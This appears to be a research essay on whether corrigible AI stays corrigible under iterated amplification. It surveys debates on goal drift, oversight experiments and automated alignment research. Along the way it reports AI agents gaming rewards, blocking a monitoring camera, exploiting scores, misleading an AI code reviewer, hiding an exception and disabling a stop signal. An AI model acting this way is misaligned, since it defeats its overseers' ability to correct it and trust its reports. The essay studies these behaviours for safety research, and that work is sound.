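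Christiano mostly set aside the risk that the agent's predictions fail in situations unlike its training. He thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the agent fail and train it on them. He conceded that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against such failures, because they may affect the corrigibility itself.

### Stability inherited from the overseer

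An agent with its own goal usually has reason to keep that goal, because abandoning it would make achieving it less likely. Arthur, an approval-directed agent, has no such built-in reason to stay as it is. When it considers changing how it makes decisions, it predicts how Hugh, its overseer, would rate the change. Christiano concludes in an essay on Arbital that such an agent inherits its stability or instability from its overseer.

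If Hugh would reject any change that made Arthur harder to correct, Arthur will stay correctable. But suppose Hugh is tired of questions and approves letting Arthur sign contracts under $5,000 without asking. Hugh now sees fewer of Arthur's mistakes, so he has less reason to object when Arthur proposes raising the limit to $20,000. Arthur follows Hugh's approval at each step, but Hugh ends up with less control than he would have wanted at the start.

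As a partial remedy, Christiano's essay suggests that Hugh sometimes require Arthur to consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows the answer. An agent that asks only when it is unsure will never ask when it is confidently wrong. However, Hugh has to keep insisting on this.

In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano acknowledged a related gap. A good reasoner should be able to recognize that its own reasoning may be flawed and act cautiously as a result. An approval-directed agent will be cautious if its overseer wants caution, but the design leaves it to the human to work out how to reason about one's own flaws.

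### How much distortion survives a round

A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Let *x*ₙ be the distortion after round *n*, on some scale that leaves out changes of mind Hugh would accept. Each round carries over *k* times the old distortion and adds a new error *d*:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *k* × *x*ₙ + *d*.

The value of *k* combines two effects. A distortion may grow because it affects the advice that the copies give Hugh, and it may shrink because Hugh and the copies find and remove part of it. Suppose it would double each round if nobody corrected it. The table shows the distortion under different amounts of correction, if it starts at zero and each round adds an error of 0.02.

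| Share removed each round | *k* | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 3.7 |

When *k* is below 1, the distortion settles at *d*/(1 − *k*), which is 0.04 in the first row, so correction limits the distortion but never removes it entirely. When *k* is 1, the distortion grows by *d* each round, and when *k* is above 1, it compounds. The difference is hard to see in the early rounds. The last two rows differ by only 0.05 after five rounds, but by a factor of nine after twenty.

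These figures are illustrative. No one has measured *k* for iterated amplification, although researchers have measured some kinds of drift in AI models.

If Christiano is right about the basin, *k* is below 1 when the distortion is small, but it may be higher when the distortion is large. Suppose *k* is 0.5 for distortions below 0.3 and 1.2 for larger ones, and the distortion has settled at 0.04. If one bad round then adds an error of 0.2, the distortion rises to 0.22 and falls below 0.05 within five rounds. If the bad round adds 0.3 instead, the distortion rises to 0.32, and ten rounds later it has reached 2.5. So safety depends on how rare large errors are, as well as on how well the agents correct small ones.

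The model also treats distortion as a single quantity. In practice there are many kinds, and each could have its own *k*.

### Drift in what correction means

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, doubts that a corrigible agent would correct every kind of distortion. If developers could measure corrigibility accurately, they could train on that measure and expect corrigibility to increase. But the measure would have to detect why an agent acted, because a deceptive agent can take the same actions as a corrigible one. Without such a measure, the agent has to monitor itself, which requires it to understand what corrigibility is, want to keep it and succeed in steering its own development. New ideas could interfere with any of these, including the agent's understanding of what it means to be corrected.

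Byrnes illustrated this with a story about an agent that wants to help its supervisor and has an instinct to adopt her attitudes towards other people. After reading a psychology textbook, the agent realizes how much she loves her best friend, and it gradually starts to care about the friend too. It then wonders what it would do if the supervisor tried to hurt her friend, and resolves not to help her in that case. The case will probably never arise, but if the supervisor tells the agent to obey her without exceptions, it will secretly keep this exception. The agent now regards the correction as a danger to someone it cares about, so further rounds won't remove the distortion.

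Such an agent could look almost perfectly corrigible. Byrnes gave the example of one that does whatever its supervisor wants unless this would wipe out the frogs of the Amazon. The exception would hardly ever matter, but the agent would work against anyone who tried to remove the exception.

He also argued that a mind can drift in a huge number of ways, perhaps a million, and that the basin has to correct all of them. If it had an independent 99.9% chance of correcting each one, the chance of correcting them all would be 37% for a thousand ways and practically zero for a million.

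Rohin Shah replied that a single argument can cover many cases at once. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 implies that 1 + 1 isn't 3, isn't 4 and so on forever, but that doesn't make it improbable. Another participant pointed out that Byrnes's reasoning would also show that valleys don't exist, since the ground has to rise in every direction from the bottom. Valleys exist because the slopes in different directions have common geological causes and aren't independent. These replies refute the calculation, but they don't supply a single argument that covers every kind of drift, and Byrnes's story about the friend requires only one kind to go uncorrected.

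Shah also thought drift was a problem for any goal, and that more intelligent agents would be better at preventing it. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble his brain is in trouble, but an adult who knows what the buttons do can avoid them. Byrnes answered that an agent might become dangerous before it learned to keep its goals stable. An agent also can't know what an idea will do to its goals until it has thought the idea through, and by then it may not want its old goals back.

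One of Byrnes's suggestions was to save an earlier version of the agent, run it from time to time and let it cancel changes it considers harmful. This could catch the exception for the friend, because the earlier version has no attachment to her. But the earlier version is less capable, so it might not understand the newer one well enough to find the exception, which is the difficulty Hugh had with Arthur.

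Another participant noticed that the discussion had mixed up two claims: that a corrigible agent will stay corrigible because it notices and fixes its own errors, and that a partly corrigible agent will help people finish making it corrigible. He found the second less plausible, because a rough definition of "do what we want" may contain gaps that an agent following it has no reason to repair. Shah agreed that it was much less obvious how good the initial definition had to be. Christiano's argument depends on both claims, since the first agent will certainly be imperfect.

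More intelligence could also weaken corrigibility. Yudkowsky worried that an AI might follow a principle that made it seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it reconsidered that principle with greater intelligence. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the agent reasons, rather than be a separate principle it could reinterpret. But an agent that carries out long projects has to learn when to abandon a plan that no longer serves its purpose, and it might learn to abandon the plan of obeying Hugh too. People are a partial counterexample, since they are good at abandoning a failing approach to a small task but often go years without reconsidering their main priorities.

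### One bad update to a space probe

A defender of the basin compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that its operators can reach only by radio. If the probe reprograms itself when it receives the right message, the operators can change almost anything about it, even the programming language it accepts, so it doesn't matter much which language they start with. Similarly, if an AI follows instructions only when people ask politely, they can politely ask it to become one that follows all instructions.

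The analogy also shows how the ability to make corrections can be lost. If the operators upload software that doesn't work, the probe won't respond to any later signal, however many earlier mistakes they had fixed. If one update in a thousand has this effect, the operators have a 2% chance of losing contact within 20 updates and a 63% chance within a thousand. An agent that changes a little whenever it learns something could go through a thousand updates quickly.

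The defender answered that the operators and the AI would look for such errors together, so an error could survive only if all their methods missed it. He also thought a properly designed system would refuse a command openly, as a computer does when a user lacks permission to open a file. Byrnes agreed that AI systems could help, but he thought the task was harder than finding existing flaws, because the AI also has to ensure that nothing it learns later will change its idea of correction.

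Developers have an advantage over the probe's operators, because they can keep the old agent and return to it if the new one goes wrong. Byrnes allowed that an AI is easier to restore than a human brain, but asked how anyone would know when to restore one. Months might pass between an agent reading something and its goals changing as a result.

### Leaving the problem to the next agent

In *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* (2025), Michael Dickens argued more generally against relying on AI to align its successors. He criticized AI companies' plan to have slightly superhuman AI work out how to align much more capable AI. Iterated amplification partly resembles this plan, since each agent helps Hugh oversee the next.

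Dickens points out that nobody knows how hard the problem is, that nobody has ever used this method and that failure would be catastrophic, but he doesn't argue that any particular step will fail. He compares the companies to a space agency that wants to land on the moon before anyone has invented metalworking, and that reports good progress because it has switched from maple rockets to oak ones. The best defence he can think of is that other companies would otherwise build superintelligent AI by even worse methods. He thinks this defence is wrong but understandable, and he criticizes the companies for not admitting publicly how risky their plan is.

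*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) gives a more hopeful version. Developers first create AI agents that are as trustworthy as the most trustworthy and competent people, then direct them to solve the remaining problems of aligning far more capable systems. Others would keep humans closely involved, because aligning a successor raises the original alignment problem again, and an agent no smarter than a person shouldn't try to solve it alone.

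In terms of the model, the two-step plan starts with very little distortion, and human involvement might increase the share that each round removes. Dickens could accept both points. He doesn't need *k* to be above 1, because he objects to betting everything on a number that nobody knows. Christiano's essay replied to people who think any false move leads to disaster. His argument that many mistakes are recoverable is some comfort, but developers can't tell from it whether the remaining risk is small enough to take.

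### Approval without amplification

Byrnes has since tried to keep approval-direction while dropping the training scheme that came with it. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, he argues that agents made by iterated amplification would be too weak to play an important role in causing or preventing a catastrophe from superintelligent AI. But he thinks approval could still work as a motive in an AI whose learning resembles the brain's.

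Byrnes's evidence is that people take pride in their character, like the man who won't trick an honest friend he admires. He hypothesizes that the pleasure of imagining such a friend's approval comes from an innate drive in the brain, which he calls "Approval Reward". The drive can make people act honestly even when they are sure nobody will find out, but other motives can outweigh it.

The admired person doesn't need to understand the work. A physicist might try to behave in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither could evaluate string theory. This kind of approval therefore doesn't require an amplified overseer, but it can't replace one either. It might make Arthur honest about the flour contract without helping anyone judge whether the contract is good.

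A commenter objected that if imagined approval diverges from what is good, no feedback will correct the divergence. In iterated amplification, the real Hugh rates some actions in every round, which is one of the few things that could keep *k* below 1. An agent guided only by an imagined Hugh would lack this correction, and even a sincere admirer can be wrong about his hero's views. Byrnes replied that he has no plan for aligning AI and is studying how such motives work in people, hoping to find one.

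### Does corrigibility reinforce itself?

Eight years after Christiano's essay, Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, still presented the basin as a hypothesis. They propose training language models whose only overriding goal is to empower a particular person to guide and correct them. Becoming more corrigible might help such a model achieve this goal, and they write that corrigibility "may be self-reinforcing".

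The goal is stricter than ordinary helpfulness. If the person tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry and it donates the unexpired cans to a food bank instead, Potham and Harms count this as a failure, because the agent pursued something other than the person's control. They plan to train models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and test whether corrigibility persists through further training and long periods of operation. The paper is a research agenda and reports no results from these tests.

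*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proves a result about a narrower property. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives an agent no reason to avoid shutdown or goal changes that come through proper channels. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing a task, and there is an even chance that its operator will tell it to stop. Disabling the stop signal reduces its reward by 1. The robot would get 5 on average by obeying the signal and 9 by disabling it, so it disables the signal. Hudson changes the incentives in three steps.

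1. Let the robot ignore the signal for free. This is worth 10, so the robot no longer gains by paying to disable it.
2. Score each action by the reward the robot predicts it would get if it ignored the signal, whether or not it does. Working normally scores 10 and disabling the signal scores 9.
3. Add a small bonus, say 0.1, for obeying. Working normally and obeying now scores 10.1, which is the best available.

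The robot receives this score immediately and gives later rewards no weight, so it loses nothing by stopping. It prefers obeying even if its predictions are inaccurate, because an error in an action's predicted value changes the scores for obeying and ignoring by the same amount, and the bonus still makes obeying score higher.

Hudson extends the method to agents that create other agents. Each agent can refuse updates to everything it creates, and to everything those agents create, but gets the bonus for accepting them. A penalty discourages it from creating agents that lack the same kind of goal. Hudson proves that an agent with this goal has no incentive to resist proper updates or to create successors that would resist them.

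The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create the wrong kind of agent. In practice, it may be hard even to define when one agent has created another. Hudson's two experiments used single agents in small grid worlds, and none of them created a successor. In one experiment, the agent could disable an authorized tile and an unauthorized tile, either of which might shut it down. Agents trained with the new method usually disabled only the unauthorized tile, and agents trained in other ways almost never did.

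Hudson's theorem shows that an agent with exactly the right goal can pass it on. Christiano made the stronger claim that an agent with roughly the right goal would help improve that goal. In the model, the distortion in Hudson's case starts at zero and stays there, so the case gives no information about *k*.

Hudson also notes that even if an agent is willing to accept updates, people might not have a good one to send. If the agent's work is beyond human understanding, they may be unable to specify how the agent should change.

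## What do tests with AI models as assistants to the overseer show?

An agent that accepts correction still needs an overseer who notices when it is wrong. Researchers have used language models as the overseer's assistants, but they have mostly tested the assistance, the training on the overseer's ratings, and the repeated rounds separately.

### Questions the judge can't answer alone

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested an AI model as an assistant to human judges. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen each person's four questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three correctly.

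The conversations raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have got 75% of the questions right by accepting the model's answer every time. Each of the 192 people had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly, which is worse than guessing. On these questions, the average shift in confidence would move someone from 50% to 69% confidence in the wrong answer. These cases matter most, because an overseer improves on an agent's own judgment only by rejecting the agent's mistakes.

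Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to be reliable. But they moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating. It is consistent with Palod and colleagues' experiment, where people who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 with weak AI models as the judges, though their judges also became less accurate when the model they were judging was right.

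Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people did better than the model. In 40 of them, the person got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by asking the question in several ways. In another 20, the model itself supported the right answer in that conversation. Looking for contradictions works on a model that makes careless mistakes, but it would be much less useful against one that is consistently wrong or hides its errors well.

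A 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, because people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. A simple strategy may explain some of the gain. Suppose Hugh knows the answers to 30 out of 100 questions, and the model gets 75% right on any topic. If he answers those 30 himself and copies the model's answers to the other 70, he can expect to get about 82 right without evaluating anything the model tells him. He would do no better than the model if it knew everything he knows.

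### Twenty minutes of research

The second study gave the judges more time and a different kind of help. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

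People with the list got 73% right and people without it got 74%. In the first batch of 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse. In the second batch, where participants were paid $15 for each correct answer, the list made no clear difference. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have produced a better result. The flour contract example has the same weakness, since its outcome depended on somebody thinking to ask about clause 31.

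Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may conclude that the whole answer is right.

If seeing the answer first causes the problem, Hugh could form his own view before he looks at Arthur's proposal. A small comparison group gives this idea little support. Ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and got 73% right, no better than the 106 people in the main study. Their scores varied far more, however. Two of them got about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two others got 50% and 58%.

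Recchia and colleagues then tried distillation on a small scale by teaching a model to judge as well as the best participants. They trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two top performers had researched their questions. The model wrote similar records for 362 new questions and used them to choose its answers, but it did no better than when asked directly. Splitting GPT-4's answers into separate facts and checking each by web search did not help either. In the first study, GPT-3.5 had imitated the ways participants questioned it, and imitating the most successful participant raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. That participant had held unusually long conversations, so the gain may have come from giving the model more chances to reconsider.

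Seventy-two records are very few, and a larger set might have worked. As far as Recchia and colleagues know, nobody has publicly reported a method that beats showing human judges a modern frontier model's preferred answer and its argument. Debate's earlier successes came from comparing it with an adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. That adviser is easy to improve on, because trusting it is no better than guessing.

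### Approving a step before its result

Helping Hugh judge is useful only if training on his judgments produces a better agent. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this part of the scheme with MONA, which rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it gives a step no credit for rewards that come later.

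In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward if the program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. If programs passed thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones 95% of the time, for example, trivial tests would get more reward. Under MONA, the model kept writing useful tests. An overseer might rate thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.2, and the program's later success would not change those ratings.

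In a second experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them, and ordinary training taught it to covertly include details about the applicant that the summary was meant to leave out. In the third, an agent in a small grid world earned rewards for pushing boxes into a hole, while a camera was meant to stop it after the first box. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera's view and push in more boxes. MONA prevented both behaviors without the overseer needing to recognize either.

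A MONA agent also gives up good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee, such as the chess sacrifice that Hugh would rate a blunder. MONA needs amplification more than ordinary training does, because all of the agent's long-term planning has to come through the overseer's approval. The experiments did not combine MONA with amplification. An AI model or a programmed rule served as the overseer, and the tasks for language models had only two steps.

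MONA's results seem to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that shopping advisers became more honest when the rater saw what happened after the purchase. But those advisers could not change what the rater later saw. Rewarding an agent for later results gives it a reason to interfere with what the rater sees if it is able to, for example by blocking a camera.

### A chain of guards

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when each overseen model goes on to oversee a more capable one. They had AI models play games in which a Guard tries to oversee a Houdini, usually a stronger model that tries to outwit it. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that the whole chain of oversight succeeds when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. The scale comes from chess, where a 400-point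 lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success of the best chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw that another model put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

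Debate looks best, but a judge who guesses also wins half the time.

To get these figures, Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as a Guard, *G*, and another as a Houdini, *H*. The Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

They then estimated how both ratings change with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. In their general model, a player's rating is flat while the player is too weak to understand the game, rises as ability increases, and is flat again once further ability no longer helps.

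A chain divides the total gap in ability into *n* equal steps. The first Guard oversees a model one step stronger than itself, which then becomes the Guard for the next model, and so on. The chain succeeds only if the Guard wins every game, so its chance of success is the product of the Guard's chances in all *n* games. Engels and colleagues calculated this product for every *n* from 1 to 20 and took the highest.

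Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard but add more games it must win. The illustrative figures below use the paper's formula for a total gap of 800 points and assume that both ratings rise one point for every point of general ability. In the middle columns, a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, while in the last column the two are evenly matched.

| Number of steps | Guard's chance in each game, with the advantage | Whole chain, with the advantage | Whole chain, evenly matched |
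|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

With the advantage, four steps are best. If the advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the total gap. Without an advantage, every extra step makes the chain worse, because the Guard is unlikely to win at any step and has to win more times. Dividing the gap into small steps therefore helps when checking is easier than deceiving for players of equal ability, but it does not make oversight reliable by itself.

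In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra ability helped Guards more than Houdinis, and the best number of oversight steps grew with the ability gap. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped Houdinis more, and two steps were best for medium gaps and one step for larger gaps. Success generally fell in all four games as the gap widened.

The percentages are not forecasts for iterated amplification, because Engels and colleagues ran single games between existing models and calculated the results for chains without running any. The calculation multiplies the chances at each step, which assumes that failures at different steps are independent, although related models often make the same mistakes. It also treats a Houdini that loses as a trustworthy Guard for the next game, but catching a model in a game of Mafia doesn't change its goals. The models tried to deceive because the researchers told them to,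 and the weaker ones may not have been very good at it.

Recchia and colleagues point out that the favourable trend in Debate may also have arisen because the stronger judges knew more of the answers, since the questions stayed equally hard as the judges became more capable. That would be less encouraging for Hugh, whose assistants need to judge answers that none of them could have given.

### Weak teachers and strong students

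An earlier experiment did train a chain of models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a weak model label examples and trained a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured how much this closed the performance gap between the weak model and the stronger model trained on correct answers. If those two would get 60% and 80% right, a stronger model that gets 70% right after training on the weak model's labels has closed half the gap.

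On chess puzzles, the researchers placed two models of intermediate size between the weakest model and the strongest, and trained each later model on the labels of the one before. The final student recovered more of the gap than one that learned directly from the weakest model, especially when it was large. The researchers still concluded that simple bootstrapping of this kind would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. Each teacher labelled the puzzles without assistance. The experiment also measured correct chess moves, so it can't show whether a chain would pass on someone's intentions.

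Anthropic announced in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it had set AI agents to search for better methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the work in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods for judging which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

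One of their methods, which recovered 93%, searched inside the strong model for a pattern that consistently separated right answers from wrong ones. It then gave more weight to the weak teacher's labels where they agreed with that pattern. This is related to Christiano's informed oversight, because it uses information already in the strong model to correct the teacher.

The agents could not see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on those answers. Some exploited the scores by changing one prediction at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the answer. Others trained many versions of a model and kept the one that scored highest by chance. On programming problems, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

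The score is also the main reason to be cautious about the 97%. Hugh needs a method for training agents on questions whose answers nobody has, but these agents found their method by checking it against answers that thousands of people and programs could supply. The method also has to work in other settings. Of two methods the researchers tried on mathematics and programming, one worked on both and the other only on mathematics. When they used another of the agents' best methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been due to chance.

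### AI researchers that fix other models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a task closer to Hugh's. The agents had to train models to avoid ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deceiving people, agreeing with a user's false belief or hiding uncertainty. A few months earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced some failures of this kind with little human help.

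For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and shared the result with each other. They could not use answers written by a stronger model or examples from the tests. Each failure had three to five tests, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which rewards progress on all of them. For example, with two tests, a method that closes 90% of the gap to a perfect result on one and 10% on the other scores 30%, while a method that closes 50% of the gap on each scores 50%. A method scored zero if there was even one test it did not improve.

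The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the improvements also showed up in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized for a single test, the improvement didn't generalize, and training an agent to satisfy one rater may have the same problem.

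Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and paid them for up to eight hours' work each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that these researchers addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is uneven because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Giving an agent a human idea to start from made no difference to its results.

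The researchers confirmed that an agent had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its code, for instance by planning how to make a forbidden technique sound acceptable. This behaviour makes training on approval risky, though none of these eight attempts reached the top three. Claude Opus 4.8 also did the checking, so the true number may be higher if the agents and the reviewer have the same blind spots.

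One of the experiments resembles a round of amplification, with a weaker model helping to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

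That is a strong result for so little data, but Sonnet had been optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, whereas Petri was an independent check in the experiments on small models. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks, which a scheme with many rounds would require.

The agents took over a real part of the overseer's work by finding out how to train the next model. Human intentions entered the process through people's decisions about which ten failures mattered and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can do nothing about a failure that has no test. They chose failures with good tests partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned that automated researchers could make mistakes that people can't detect.

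### Measuring drift over twenty cycles

Sonnet's work on Opus was a single step, but Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measured change over many cycles of self-improvement. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. In each of up to 20 cycles, the model answered, and the system assessed the answer and wrote a new prompt asking for a better one. *SAHOO* calls the result of each prompt an improved model, but the procedure it describes revises answers without retraining the model.

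Their Goal Drift Index compares each new answer with the first model's, on four measures that each run from 0 to 1:

drift = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.12 × change in vocabulary + 0.21 × change in format + 0.29 × change in the overall distribution of answers.

The weights came from a small set of examples in which people had judged whether the model had drifted. Comparing with the first model is sensible because it can reveal small changes that add up.

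| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Drift rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles, below the limit of 0.44. This looks like the case in which *k* is below 1 and distortion settles. But the system stopped any task whose drift passed the limit, which helps keep the average below it. Sahoo and colleagues report no runs without their safeguards, so we can't tell how much the safeguards reduced drift. The paper also gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. It counts 3,780 cycles, or 20 per task, although tasks were meant to stop when they converged, typically after eight or nine cycles.

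Even with consistent figures, the index would be a poor measure of whether the model still does what someone intends. Suppose Arthur first says that Hugh can leave the flour contract early but owes a fee, and later says that he owes no fee. Almost all the words are the same. With changes of 0.02 in meaning, 0.05 in vocabulary, 0 in format and 0.02 in distribution, the drift is about 0.02. Suppose instead that Arthur keeps the first answer, which is correct, but rewrites it as a long, detailed list. With changes of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the drift is 0.45, and the system stops. These invented numbers show how the index can pass a harmful reversal and reject a harmless change of style.

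The index also counts improvements as drift, because correcting a wrong first answer moves the model away from its starting point. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first model already had the wrong aim, a model that stayed close to it would keep that aim.

The rules that the system checked separately are closer to intent, because people wrote them to describe what they wanted. The model broke none of the rules for programming and mathematics, where a machine can check most of them. It broke rules 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, including 91 cases of making things up and 48 of overconfidence. Quality also rose least in those tasks.

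To estimate *k* for iterated amplification, researchers would have to ask the original overseer, after each round, how far the agent's behaviour had moved from what he wanted. He would need help to judge the later agents, and that help would come from the agents he was judging. An experiment could avoid this by using tasks the overseer can judge without help and giving the agents only part of his information or time.
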